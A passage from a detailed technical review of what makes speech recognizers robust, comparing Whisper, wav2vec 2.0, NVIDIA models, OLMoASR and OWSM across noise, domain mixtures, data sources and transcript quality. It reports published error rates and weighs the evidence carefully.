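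NVIDIA's recognizer is the strongest challenge to the view that Whisper's success comes from its enormous web collection. It averages 12.0%, slightly better than Whisper. Much of this comes from training on corpora that are also used in the test. Its Hugging Face page, *stt_en_conformer_ctc_large*, lists LibriSpeech, Switchboard, *Wall Street Journal* recordings, VoxPopuli and Common Voice among its training data. But TED-LIUM, CORAAL, CHiME-6, AMI and Fleurs are not listed. On those sets, counting both versions of AMI, NVIDIA's recognizer averages 18.7%, Whisper 17.2% and the matched wav2vec 2.0 model 38.5%. A mixture of existing corpora, with thousands of hours rather than hundreds of thousands, therefore brought most of Whisper's improvement over wav2vec 2.0 on datasets the mixture did not include.

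Whisper's lead is clearer on long recordings. Radford and colleagues also ran both recognizers on seven collections of talks, podcasts, interviews and earnings calls, with some recordings lasting hours, and Whisper did better on all seven. One was CORAAL, where NVIDIA's recognizer had been ahead on short segments (13.5% against 16.2%). Results on long recordings also depend on how a program divides the audio and joins the pieces. Whisper's developers had written special rules for this, so the comparison doesn't measure only how well each recognizer handles unfamiliar speech.

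### Noise

The 13 sets differ from LibriSpeech in many ways at once. Radford and colleagues isolated the effect of noise by adding it to test-clean, which kept the words and voices the same. They used white noise (a steady hiss) and pub noise (the indistinct chatter of a crowded room). They varied the signal-to-noise ratio from 40 decibels, where the noise is barely noticeable, to −10, where it has ten times the power of the speech.

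At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, many of the other 14 recognizers made fewer errors than Whisper. Their error rates rose faster than Whisper's as the noise grew, and all 14 did worse than Whisper in pub noise when the ratio was below 10 decibels. NVIDIA's two recognizers, which were also broadly trained, did best under light noise, so Whisper outperformed them only under heavy noise.

Artificial noise is an imperfect substitute for real noise. The Deep Speech 2 model had a WER of 45.05% on newspaper sentences with simulated street and café noise, and 21.79% on sentences that people read aloud in such places.

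De Oliveira and colleagues found that broad training didn't overcome the distortion caused by noise-removal programs. They ran their noisy recordings through five of these programs. Four improved wav2vec 2.0's accuracy, but all five reduced Whisper's. The error rate of the largest Whisper model in the study rose from 5.9% to between 8.6% and 22.1%. The researchers suspect that Whisper's training data contained plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the artifacts these programs leave. But the human listeners also did worse on the processed recordings, so the programs may have destroyed some of the speech.

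Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners on sentences in two kinds of noise, with some of the speakers wearing cotton face masks. UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that people generally did better than wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. The exception was a later model, Whisper large-v3, which matched people in pub noise and beat them in every other condition. It was trained on more than 500 years of speech. The listeners needed only the speech they heard in a normal upbringing, so more hours of training data can't be the only route to robustness.

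Other tests found different limits to Whisper's abilities. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* summarizes an experiment on second-language English in noise, in which a large Whisper model was the only one of four recognizers to match or exceed people, and only when the noise was mild. In another, echo alone raised Whisper's WER by 2 to 16 points, depending on the model's size. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that an unnamed recognizer of the same general type had error rates above 80% in heavy noise and produced largely unintelligible transcripts of overlapping voices. People were still about 80% accurate on key words when the noise was as loud as the speech. That test had only nine listeners and took some of its human results from earlier work, so it's weak evidence about the size of the gap between people and the recognizer.

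### Professional transcribers

A single listener is an unreliable standard, but Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers. They took 25 recordings from Kincaid46, a collection that a blogger compiled to compare transcription services. It includes scripted and unscripted broadcasts, phone and internet calls, and meetings. They sent the recordings to five services, four of which used only human transcribers and one of which gave its transcribers computer assistance.

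The computer-assisted service had the lowest WER, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's. The purely human services were only a fraction of a point better than Whisper. This comparison is more demanding than the one with crowd workers, because the transcribers are professionals and the recordings are ordinary.

Twenty-five recordings are too few to settle differences of a fraction of a point. Whisper also benefited from beam search and its rules for long audio, including one that retries a passage when the output becomes too repetitive. And because the developers don't mention Kincaid46 among the sets they checked for overlap, some of its transcripts could have been in the training data. These caveats don't make it likely that Whisper is far behind professionals on such recordings, but Radford and colleagues' claim that it is "very close to human-level" applies only to this mix of broadcasts,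 calls and meetings.

### What else differed

The matched pair fixes the test-clean score and almost nothing else.

| | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Whisper Large V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hours | 960 | 680,000 |
| Sources | Audiobooks | Many kinds of web audio |
| Transcripts | Text of the books | Filtered web captions |
| Languages | English | English and 96 others |
| Parameters | 317 million | 1,550 million |
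| Output | Letters for each slice of audio | Text that depends on the text so far |
| Last stage of training | LibriSpeech | Web captions without speaker labels |

The other released models make some of these differences unlikely explanations. Training on multiple languages seems to matter little, since Whisper Medium averages 13.0% on the 13 sets and its English-only counterpart 13.2%. The number of parameters can't account for much either, given how well Whisper Tiny and Whisper Small do. Large V2 was trained for longer than the original Large model and used SpecAugment and other techniques against overfitting. But the original, without those techniques, also scored 2.7% on test-clean and averaged 12.9%.

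The decoder, the part of Whisper that generates the text, is harder to rule out. Radford and colleagues suspect that it contributes, because it works as a language model conditioned on the audio. They suggest testing this by training a version of Whisper without a decoder or by adding a language model to wav2vec 2.0. The errors that Patman and Chodroff collected are consistent with this suspicion. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to produce grammatical sentences with invented content.

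A decoder is clearly not enough to make a recognizer robust. S2T Large has one with the same general layout as Whisper's, but it was trained only on LibriSpeech. Its word error rate on test-clean is almost the same as Whisper Small's (3.3% against 3.4%), but its average on the other sets is 38.3%, compared with 14.8% for Whisper Small. A decoder also doesn't seem necessary for most of the gain. NVIDIA's recognizer predicts text for each slice of audio separately, as wav2vec 2.0 does, and still comes close to Whisper on the datasets missing from its training list. A decoder trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of captions could still help, particularly in heavy noise, where context is most useful.

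The remaining differences between the LibriSpeech recognizers and Whisper are the hours of training data, its sources, its transcripts and the fine-tuning, and these all change together. NVIDIA's recognizer shows that robustness doesn't require web captions or 100,000 hours of data. Like Whisper, it was trained on varied labeled speech and had no final stage devoted to LibriSpeech alone, and the scores of released models can't separate the effects of those two factors. Ngo and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation. Separating the causes requires training experiments, such as the one in which Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on smaller fractions of its data.

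### Tests that fine-tuned models won

In-domain fine-tuning sometimes gives lower error rates than diverse training data. On the multilingual part of VoxPopuli, Whisper had a WER of 13.6%, while three models pre-trained with self-supervision and fine-tuned on the dataset had 8.1%, 9.1% and 10.6%. Whisper did better on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks in several languages, with a WER of 7.3% compared with 9.7% and 10.9% for two of the same fine-tuned models.

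Radford and colleagues point to the amount of matching data. Multilingual LibriSpeech offers 10 hours of training speech per language, and VoxPopuli offers about ten times as much. VoxPopuli recordings were also a major source of pre-training data for the rival models. So about 100 hours of matching speech, together with pre-training on similar recordings, could outweigh Whisper's much larger but mostly English collection, whereas 10 hours could not. The papers standardized text differently, which makes the smaller differences unreliable but probably can't explain a gap of more than five points.

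Other researchers have found similar exceptions. *Novel Speech Recognition Systems Applied to Forensics within Child Exploitation* compares the two families in seven languages. Whisper made fewer errors overall, especially in poor acoustic conditions, but wav2vec 2.0 was better on Spanish Common Voice. *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024) describes a wav2vec 2.0 model that had extra pre-training on classroom audio before fine-tuning. It came close to Whisper or beat it on every group of recordings, and its largest advantage was in a class full of babbling children. There, Whisper mixed the background voices into the teacher's speech and once repeated the word "the" 206 times in a row.

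## Training on several public or in-house domains at once

Researchers who train their own recognizers can keep the model the same and change only the training recordings. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they train one recognizer on a single domain, such as audiobooks, and another on several domains, then test both on a domain that neither was trained on. Any difference in results is then unlikely to come from model design or in-domain fine-tuning, but it could still come from data size, because the easiest way to make a training set more varied is to add recordings.

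### Google's in-house recordings

In *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) trained a recognizer on about 162,000 hours of English speech from six sources at Google. These were YouTube videos (117,000 hours), dictation (18,000), voice search (16,000), speech to Google Home devices (8,000), call-center recordings (1,000) and other searches (1,000). They also trained recognizers on parts of this data, each using a recurrent neural network and the same separate language model. They chose "Telephony", a set of conversational phone recordings, as the held-out domain.

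| Training data | Approximate hours | WER on Telephony (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice search and dictation | 34,000 | 31.4 |
| Call-center | 1,000 | 27.8 |
| YouTube | 117,000 | 24.2 |
| All six sources | 162,000 | 20.9 |
| Telephony itself | 700 | 13.5 |

The recognizer trained on all the data made 14% fewer errors than the one trained on YouTube alone, but it also had 38% more hours of training audio. The YouTube videos were already diverse, covering many subjects and settings.

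One of the training domains was also similar to the held-out domain. Narayanan and colleagues took 50 recordings from each domain, summarized the acoustics of each recording as a list of numbers, and measured how much the domains overlapped. Telephony was closest to the call-center recordings. This probably explains why 1,000 hours of call-center speech gave better results on Telephony than 34,000 hours of voice search and dictation. It might also explain much of the advantage of the full mixture over YouTube alone, but the paper doesn't test this by training a recognizer on everything except the call-center recordings.

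Even training on the full mixture closed only about 31% of the gap between the YouTube recognizer and the one trained on 700 hours of Telephony. Fine-tuning the mixture recognizer on ten hours of Telephony closed the rest, bringing its WER to 13.2%.

Artificially varying the training audio didn't help with Telephony, the unfamiliar domain. When Narayanan and colleagues added simulated background noise to some of the training audio, WER on noisy dictation fell from 24.5% to 15.5%, but WER on Telephony rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. Simulating the distortion from audio compression raised Telephony WER to 22.8%.

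The call-center recognizer had a WER of 97.8% on dictation, mostly because of a mismatch in sampling rate rather than narrow training. Call-center audio is sampled at 8 kHz, which leaves out the upper half of the frequencies in the dictation recordings. When the researchers reduced the dictation audio to the same rate, WER fell to 24.1%.

### Five public corpora

Google's recordings are private, but Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Facebook with corpora that other researchers can obtain (*Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, 2021). They trained a 270-million-parameter model on each of five corpora and another on all five combined, about 4,500 hours of audio. The model predicts letters for each slice of audio. The WERs below are percentages, measured without a language model. The phone calls come from RT-03S, which the researchers used for validation.

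| Training data | Hours | *Wall Street Journal* | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech test-other | Phone calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 82 | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 78.3 |
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 39.1 | 49.2 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 6.8 | 36.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher (phone calls) | 2,300 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
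| All five | 4,500 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 10.7 |

Among the recognizers trained on a single corpus, the one trained on a given kind of recording did best on that kind, usually by a wide margin. The tiny *Wall Street Journal* corpus was the exception. The joint recognizer beat each of these best single-corpus recognizers on its own test, so adding unrelated speech did no harm. But these tests were all in-distribution for the joint recognizer. The out-of-distribution tests were CHiME-6 and a private collection of public social media videos, which Facebook's researchers had sorted into clean, noisy and extreme.

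| Training data | Hours | Clean videos | Extreme videos | CHiME-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 82 | 66.3 | 80.2 | 95.8 |
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 24.1 | 44.1 | 70.5 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 65.4 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 28.5 | 50.3 | 79.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 2,300 | 28.8 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
| All five | 4,500 | 16.0 | 32.9 | 56.9 |
| In-house videos | 5,000 | 14.6 | 27.9 | – |

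The joint recognizer made 34% fewer errors on clean videos, 25% fewer on extreme videos and 15% fewer on dinner parties than the best single-corpus recognizer for each. On clean videos, it came within 1.4 points of a recognizer trained on 5,000 hours of such videos. Google's mixture did far worse on Telephony, although the two held-out domains may not be equally unfamiliar to the recognizers.

Total hours weren't constant here either, since the joint recognizer was trained on about twice as many as the largest single corpus contains. Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effect of a corpus's size from that of its similarity to the test data. Still, hours alone predict the results poorly. Training on 452 hours of TED talks gave better results on the videos than training on 960 hours of audiobooks or 2,300 hours of phone calls.

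Common Voice is an exception. Its voices and microphones vary greatly, yet on the clean videos it was barely more useful than a *Wall Street Journal* corpus an eighth of its size. Part of the problem may be that its clips average 5.7 seconds, about half the length of the videos' clips. The Common Voice recognizer had a WER of 68.5% on TED-LIUM's validation clips, which average 11.3 seconds, but 47.0% on its test clips, which average 8.1. The LibriSpeech recognizer scored about the same on both (13.6% and 13.0%). If clip length is the reason, a training set with varied speakers can still be too narrow in a way that is easy to overlook.

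Unlike Google's mixture, the joint recognizer benefited from artificial distortion. Further training with added noise and echo lowered its WER on CHiME-6 from 56.9% to 51.7% but made little difference on the extreme videos (32.7% against 32.9%).

Likhomanenko and colleagues also checked which public test best predicted performance on the videos. Scores on TED-LIUM accounted for about 90% of the variation between recognizers, and scores on Common Voice for about 20%. When they combined all the tests in one regression, LibriSpeech test-clean received zero weight. That regression covered only six recognizers, but its result is a reason for caution about using test-clean as the reference for effective robustness.

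### SpeechStew

In *SpeechStew*, Chan, Park and colleagues (2021) mixed seven corpora, about 5,140 hours in all, without adjusting their proportions. Five were the sources Likhomanenko and colleagues used, though Chan and Park's team listed Common Voice at about 1,500 hours instead of 693. The other two were AMI's meetings (100 hours) and television news (50 hours). Their main model was a 100-million-parameter Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution. They trained the same design on single corpora for comparison.

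The smallest corpora benefited most from the mixture. WER fell from 28.2% to 1.3% on the *Wall Street Journal* test and from 26.1% to 9.0% on AMI's headset recordings. It fell only from 5.6% to 4.7% on Switchboard and from 2.1% to 2.0% on test-clean. A model trained on only 80 or 100 hours of speech needs more examples of almost any kind, so the large gains on the *Wall Street Journal* and AMI are weak evidence that variety itself helps.

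SpeechStew, the recognizer trained on the mixture, had a WER of 57.2% on CHiME-6, which was again held out of training. A model trained on CHiME-6's own 40 hours had a WER of 66.7%. Later fine-tuning on those hours lowered SpeechStew's WER to 40.6%. Chan and colleagues didn't test their single-corpus recognizers on CHiME-6 or hold total training hours constant, so their experiment can't show how much of the result depends on mixing.

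SpeechStew's mixture included meetings recorded from a distance, which should resemble the dinner parties in CHiME-6 more than anything in the mixture for Facebook's joint recognizer does. Yet the two recognizers had almost the same WER on CHiME-6, 57.2% and 56.9%. Because the models and training procedures also differed, this is only weak evidence that an apparent match between domains doesn't guarantee a benefit.

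Chan and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter version, which they first pre-trained on 60,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks. It did better than the smaller version on LibriSpeech and Common Voice but worse on most of the other tests, sometimes only slightly. On CallHome, WER rose from 8.3% to 10.6%. They suggest that the audiobooks may have biased the model toward one domain. If so, variety may matter in unlabeled audio too.

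### Variety in unlabeled audio

Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021), in *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 models on every combination of three domains: audiobooks from LibriSpeech (960 hours), TED talks (452 hours) and phone calls from Switchboard and Fisher (about 2,300 hours). They pre-trained every model for the same number of updates, regardless of how much data it used, then fine-tuned each on ten hours of transcribed speech from one of the three domains. For each test, they added a language model built from text in the test domain, which helped every recognizer somewhat with unfamiliar vocabulary.

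With this design, each domain can be held out in turn. The table gives WER in percent on validation recordings. In each row, fine-tuning used the same domain as the original pre-training.

| Test domain | Original pre-training audio | Original WER | After adding another unrelated domain | After adding the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TED talks | Audiobooks | 12.9 | 10.6 (phone calls) | 8.9 |
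| Audiobooks (harder set) | TED talks | 23.4 | 20.5 (phone calls) | 12.8 |
| Phone calls | Audiobooks | 36.5 | 28.9 (TED talks) | 16.1 |

Adding an unrelated domain cut errors by 13% to 21%, and adding unlabeled audio from the test domain cut them by 31% to 56%. Extra hours can't explain the difference in the first two rows, where 960 more hours of audiobooks improved audiobook recognition much more than 2,300 hours of phone calls did.

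Hsu and colleagues express the value of target-domain audio as the share of a gap that it closes:

share = (baseline WER − new WER) / (baseline WER − best WER)

The baseline was trained without audio from the target domain, the new model with unlabeled audio from it, and the best model with transcripts as well. The largest test used a 300-million-parameter model pre-trained on audiobooks, phone calls and Common Voice, then fine-tuned on LibriSpeech's 960 hours. Its WER on CallHome was 14.6%, compared with 26.4% for the baseline and 9.9% for the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on Switchboard instead. The new model therefore closed (26.4 − 14.6) / (26.4 − 9.9), or about 72%, of the gap between the baseline and the best model. Across three sets of phone calls, this share ranged from 66% to 73%.

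The baseline in that calculation was the LibriSpeech recognizer from Likhomanenko and colleagues, which had no pre-training at all, so some of the improvement may come from pre-training in general. The smaller experiments allow a stricter comparison, between models pre-trained on the two other domains and models pre-trained on all three. By that measure, adding untranscribed audio from the target domain still closed a large share of the gap, between 45% and 70% depending on the test and the fine-tuning data.

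Hsu and colleagues also tested the models on three collections outside all the pre-training and fine-tuning domains: the *Wall Street Journal*, Common Voice and VoxPopuli. After fine-tuning on ten hours of audiobooks, models pre-trained on audiobooks alone had an average WER of 19.7% on these sets. Adding TED talks to the pre-training lowered the average to 16.6%. Also adding the 2,300 hours of phone calls gave no further benefit, with an average of 17.0%.

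The third domain did help when the ten hours of fine-tuning data were phone calls, lowering the average from 21.4% to 18.9%. Hsu and colleagues report that three domains work better than two regardless of the fine-tuning data, but their average covers six sets, three of which come from the pre-training domains. On unfamiliar recordings alone, two domains are clearly better than one, but the evidence for adding a third is mixed.

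A model trained only on phone calls in both stages had a WER of 10.8% on phone calls and about 98% on the three unfamiliar sets. The cause is probably a lack of high frequencies in the training audio, which was also the cause of Google's call-center result. Likhomanenko and colleagues limited their phone-call recognizer to the frequencies that telephones carry, and its WER on TED talks was only 12.4%.

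In a further experiment, Hsu and colleagues did hold total hours constant, pre-training on 450 hours split in different proportions between TED talks and audiobooks. They fine-tuned on ten hours of TED talks and tested on audiobooks. WER was 23.1% with no audiobooks in the pre-training, 16.0% with a quarter audiobooks and 14.2% with three quarters, then rose to 15.7% with audiobooks only. They think pre-training should include some audio from the domain that supplies the fine-tuning transcripts. The result shows that pre-training on audio from the test domain helps at equal hours, but it doesn't show how well a model would do on a domain absent from the mixture.

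Sanabria, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training*, studied why phone calls are such poor preparation for audiobooks. In the earlier study, replacing audiobooks with phone calls in pre-training had nearly doubled the error rate on audiobooks. Sanabria and colleagues changed only the words, by having a speech synthesizer read the transcripts of both corpora in one voice. Switching from audiobook to phone-call transcripts then raised the error rate by just 7%, from 37.1% to 39.7%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the sound of the calls rather than their vocabulary, at least in pre-training.

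### More hours and hidden matches

The comparisons show that adding domains helps with some unfamiliar speech, and that the number of hours in a corpus poorly predicts how well a recognizer trained on it will transfer. But none of the three labeled mixtures was compared with a single-domain corpus of the same size, so the results don't show whether training on 4,500 hours of TED talks would have worked as well on Facebook's videos as training on 4,500 hours of mixed speech.

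A later experiment suggests that adding other kinds of speech helps even when the amount of matching speech barely changes. In *Loquacious Set*, Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025) combined five sources into training sets of 2,500 and 25,000 hours. The smaller set has 500 hours of VoxPopuli and the larger one 550, so nearly all the growth is in other kinds of speech. Training on the larger set lowered a 100-million-parameter model's WER on VoxPopuli from 8.8% to 7.9%. On test-other, where the matching audiobooks grew from 500 to 11,000 hours, WER fell from 10.1% to 6.0%. Parcollet and colleagues conclude that in-domain data matters most and that related data also helps. Both tests had matching training speech, however, and extra variety could help more on a domain with none.

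The other weakness is the choice of held-out set. A dataset left out of training can still closely resemble or overlap with the training data. Wirth and Peinl (2022), in *ASR in German*, tested four released German models that NVIDIA had trained on Common Voice, VoxPopuli and Multilingual LibriSpeech. On HUI, which was not among those training sets, the models had WERs between 1.9% and 2.5%. But HUI consists of LibriVox audiobooks, like Multilingual LibriSpeech, and Wirth and Peinl expect the two to overlap heavily. HUI's makers had also discarded sentences that a recognizer couldn't align with the text. On German TED talks, the same models had WERs of 32% to 36%.

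The *Wall Street Journal* and Common Voice sets in Hsu and colleagues' experiment could have a milder version of this problem, since both contain read speech, as audiobooks do. CHiME-6 is a better choice because no corpus in Facebook's mixture contains friends talking over one another at dinner, although phone calls share the informal style. The joint recognizer's advantage was smallest on CHiME-6.

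### Similar experiments in 2025 and 2026

*DeCRED* (Polok, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) followed SpeechStew's approach, but left out AMI and television news and added VoxPopuli. It trained a 172-million-parameter model on roughly 6,000 hours of speech and held out four datasets: AMI, Fleurs, Earnings-22 (company earnings calls) and GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube).

| Recognizer | Average WER on seven familiar tests (%) | Average WER on four held-out tests (%) |
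| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of public corpora | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| The same, with extra decoder training | 6.3 | 16.2 |
| Whisper Medium | 7.3 | 11.7 |

The mixture recognizer beats Whisper on the tests that match its training corpora and does much worse than Whisper on the others. The LibriSpeech recognizers show the same pattern more strongly. If Whisper's web audio included some of the held-out recordings, which outsiders can't check, the comparison makes Whisper look better than it is. Even so, a mixture of standard corpora seems to leave much unfamiliar speech uncovered.

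Results on AMI suggest that a small amount of matching speech in the training data can greatly reduce errors. SpeechStew, whose training mixture included about 100 hours of AMI, had a WER of 9.0% on the headset recordings. The recognizer from Polok and colleagues, trained without AMI, had a WER of 24.8%, close to the 26.1% that Chan and colleagues got from training on AMI alone. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the nearly 16-point gap.

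Polok and colleagues changed the model design by training an intermediate decoder layer, as well as the final one, to predict the transcript. This hardly affected WER on the familiar tests but lowered it by two points on the held-out ones, with no new data. An improvement on unfamiliar speech therefore needn't come from the training recordings, and comparisons that change both the data and the model can lead readers to credit the wrong one. The study has no single-domain recognizer, so it doesn't measure the benefit of mixing domains.

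Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, started from Whisper large-v3 instead of an untrained network. They fine-tuned it on ten European Portuguese corpora at once, about 347 hours in total, and held out five others. Average WER on the held-out corpora fell from 25.2% to 17.7%. The result agrees in direction with the earlier studies, but this study also lacked a single-corpus model of equal size to compare on the held-out sets.

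The improvement was uneven. WER on speech from children aged seven to ten fell from 12.2% to 4.4%, while on Common Voice it rose slightly, from 10.0% to 10.4%. Outside European Portuguese, the extra training lowered WER on African and Asian varieties of Portuguese (29.0% to 24.0%) but raised it on Brazilian Portuguese (22.2% to 27.0%) and a set of English tests (7.2% to 8.8%). The ten corpora, though varied for European Portuguese, cover a narrower range of speech than the audio Whisper was originally trained on.

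## Changing the source of the data at equal hours

In the experiments at Google and Facebook, every mixture had more hours than the single-domain corpora it was compared with, so variety and size increased together. Ngo and colleagues trained the same model on different collections of speech, each with the same number of hours. This is the most direct test of whether the source of the data matters, although the collections differ in more than variety.

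### OLMoASR

Ngo and colleagues gathered 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the public internet. They filtered this down to about 1 million hours, called OLMoASR-Mix, and used it to train a family of recognizers called OLMoASR. The models have between 39 million and 1.5 billion parameters and copy Whisper's architecture, so that differences in the results come mainly from the data. OpenAI never released Whisper's training code, so the researchers wrote their own, with larger batches and a different learning-rate schedule.

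OLMoASR performs almost as well as Whisper. On the same 14 sets of short recordings, its 244-million-parameter model has an average WER of 13.8%, compared with 13.7% for Whisper's English-only model of that size. At 769 million parameters, the averages are 12.8% and 12.4%. Whisper's robustness therefore doesn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's private collection.

Ngo and colleagues also repeated the robustness comparison with LibriSpeech test-clean as the reference set. They plotted OLMoASR against 11 recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, using the average WER on Common Voice, CORAAL, CHiME-6 and both versions of AMI. The model from the larger of their two 1.5-billion-parameter training runs and wav2vec 2.0 Large both score 2.7% on test-clean, but the OLMoASR model averages 22.7% on the five other sets, while wav2vec 2.0 Large averages 47.2%. The smallest OLMoASR model has a WER of 5.1%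 on test-clean and averages 35.1% on the other sets. The best LibriSpeech recognizer averages 38.6%, despite scoring 1.8% on test-clean.

This comparison can't identify the cause any better than the original could. But the researchers published identifiers for their training recordings, and their main models used only 440,000 of the million hours. An outsider could therefore use some of the remaining recordings as a second reference set and apply Shi and colleagues' correction, which isn't possible with Whisper.

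### Web audio against academic corpora

In their main test of data sources, Ngo and colleagues compared OLMoASR-Mix with OWSM-Eng, the English part of the data behind the Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM). OWSM is an attempt to reproduce Whisper from public datasets. *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 of these datasets, with about 180,000 hours in 150 languages. The English material includes audiobooks, TED talks, phone calls, meetings and earnings calls. OWSM-Eng is therefore also broad, much like the mixture behind SpeechStew but many times larger.

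The researchers trained a 244-million-parameter model on each collection, matching the hours seen, which means the total audio processed during training, including repeats.

| Hours seen | Use of OWSM-Eng | Use of OLMoASR-Mix | Result on short clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113,000 | One pass | One pass through a sample | Lower WER with web audio |
| 226,000 | Two passes | One pass through a larger sample | Lower WER with web audio |
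| 452,000 | Four passes | One pass through a still larger sample | WERs 0.2 points apart |

Web audio had a clearer advantage on long recordings than on short clips, where the difference at the largest setting was only 0.2 points. The short-clip result alone would suggest that the source hardly matters once a model has trained for long enough.

But many of the short-clip tests weren't zero-shot for the OWSM-Eng models. Tian and colleagues' list of training data includes the training portions of LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM, AMI, Common Voice, VoxPopuli and Fleurs, along with Switchboard. Four passes over this matching speech may be why OWSM-Eng nearly caught up at 452,000 hours, even though repeated recordings should improve a model less than new ones.

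OWSM-Eng also consists of short clips, while the web recordings came as long files that the researchers could cut into longer segments. Ngo and colleagues think this explains why web audio did so much better on long recordings. Clip length can affect training. *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2026) compared models pre-trained on different halves of a 25,000-hour collection, all fine-tuned on the same 250 hours. A random half gave a WER of 18.5%, the half with the longest clips gave 17.8%, and the whole collection gave 18.1%. OWSM's developers joined short clips together, but some of the joined recordings contained speech with no transcript, which taught the model to leave words out.

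Models trained for equal hours can also differ in how much distinct speech they were trained on. At the largest setting, the web model was trained on up to four times as many distinct hours. The fairest comparison on this point is at 113,000 hours, where each model trained on its data once and web audio gave better results.

Even that comparison may not be exactly equal. Ngo and colleagues give the size of OWSM's English data as 113,000 hours in one place and 73,000 in another. The larger figure may also count translation datasets, which pair English recordings with text in other languages. Two of these, GigaST and part of MuST-C, contain about 32,600 hours, and GigaST reuses recordings from GigaSpeech, which is also in the collection. If so, a single pass through the data would already repeat some audio.

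To avoid the overlap between training data and test sets, Ngo and colleagues compared the models on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, since OWSM-Eng was not trained on data from either. Models trained on web audio had a lower average WER on these two sets. They also did better than a baseline fitted to the three OWSM-Eng models predicted from their LibriSpeech scores.

The lower WER is more convincing than the effective robustness. Three models are very few for fitting a baseline, and LibriSpeech is in-distribution for OWSM-Eng, which contains LibriSpeech's training portion and many other audiobooks. Shi and colleagues showed with images that a reference set that is in-distribution for one group of models can make the other group look more robust than it is. The lower WER doesn't depend on the reference set, but it could be partly due to test material in the web collection, since the researchers searched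 their transcripts only for passages from TED-LIUM 3.

The result favors the web collection, but it doesn't show that greater variety was the reason. OWSM-Eng covers many kinds of speech, but very unevenly. The English-only transcription corpora on Tian and colleagues' list add up to about 25,000 hours. If the total is 73,000, most of the remainder must be audiobooks from Multilingual LibriSpeech, because the other multilingual corpora are too small. A version of OWSM-Eng with the same number of hours but fewer audiobooks might have done better on recordings of dinner parties.

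Released OWSM models show a similar pattern. The small OWSM v3.1 model has a lower WER than OLMoASR's 244-million-parameter model on test-clean (2.5% against 3.0%) and test-other (5.8% against 7.0%). But its WER is higher on Switchboard (17.4% against 13.2%) and Fleurs (10.3% against 5.0%), even though OWSM's training data included matching speech for both. OWSM also has a different model design and was trained on other languages and translation, so its data may not be the only cause of these differences.

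### YODAS and the quality of transcripts

A comparison between two web collections gives another reason not to attribute everything to variety. For *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) collected YouTube videos with Creative Commons licenses. They searched for words from Wikipedia articles in many languages, then gathered more videos from the same channels. The first version had over 500,000 hours, and its latest successor, *YODAS v3* (2026), has over a million.

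Ngo and colleagues trained models of their three smallest sizes on the English part of YODAS, about 190,000 hours. Each model saw as many hours of audio as the OLMoASR model of the same size. Training on OLMoASR-Mix gave better results at every size, by up to 2.7 points. Both collections come from the web, so academic corpora can't explain the difference. OLMoASR-Mix has more distinct hours, but the two collections also differ in how their transcripts were produced.

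YODAS has 86,400 hours with manual subtitles and 335,845 hours with automatic ones. Li and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 English utterances with manual subtitles and another on 100,000 with automatic ones. The character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but on characters, was 14.9% with manual subtitles and 32.3% with automatic ones. Deletions accounted for the difference, rising from 7.5 to 26.6 points. Although the number of utterances was equal, YODAS's automatic subtitles come in shorter pieces, averaging 3.2 seconds against 5.6 for manual ones. The model trained on them therefore probably had less audio and shorter clips as well as worse transcripts.

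The filtering of OLMoASR's data gives stronger evidence. Ngo and colleagues trained a 39-million-parameter model on about 2 million hours of web audio after removing only recordings or transcripts in languages other than English. Its average WER on the 14 short-clip tests was 37.2%. They then compared the uploaded transcripts with machine-generated ones, first for whole recordings and then for individual segments, and discarded those that disagreed too much. The same model trained on the remaining 909,000 hours averaged 20.7%.

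Removing transcripts with the same line twice in a row, which are often machine-made, was simpler and almost as effective. It lowered WER to 22.7% and left 1.2 million hours. Removing text that was mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case lowered WER only to 32.4%.

The 16.5-point improvement is much larger than any difference Ngo and colleagues report between OLMoASR-Mix and YODAS. A broad collection with poor transcripts can evidently be a worse source than a smaller, cleaner part of it. The filters may also have changed the mix of speech, because automatic subtitles are probably more common on some kinds of video than others, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate transcript quality. It still shows that any comparison of data sources is hard to interpret without knowing how their transcripts were made.

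### Image classifiers trained on different sources

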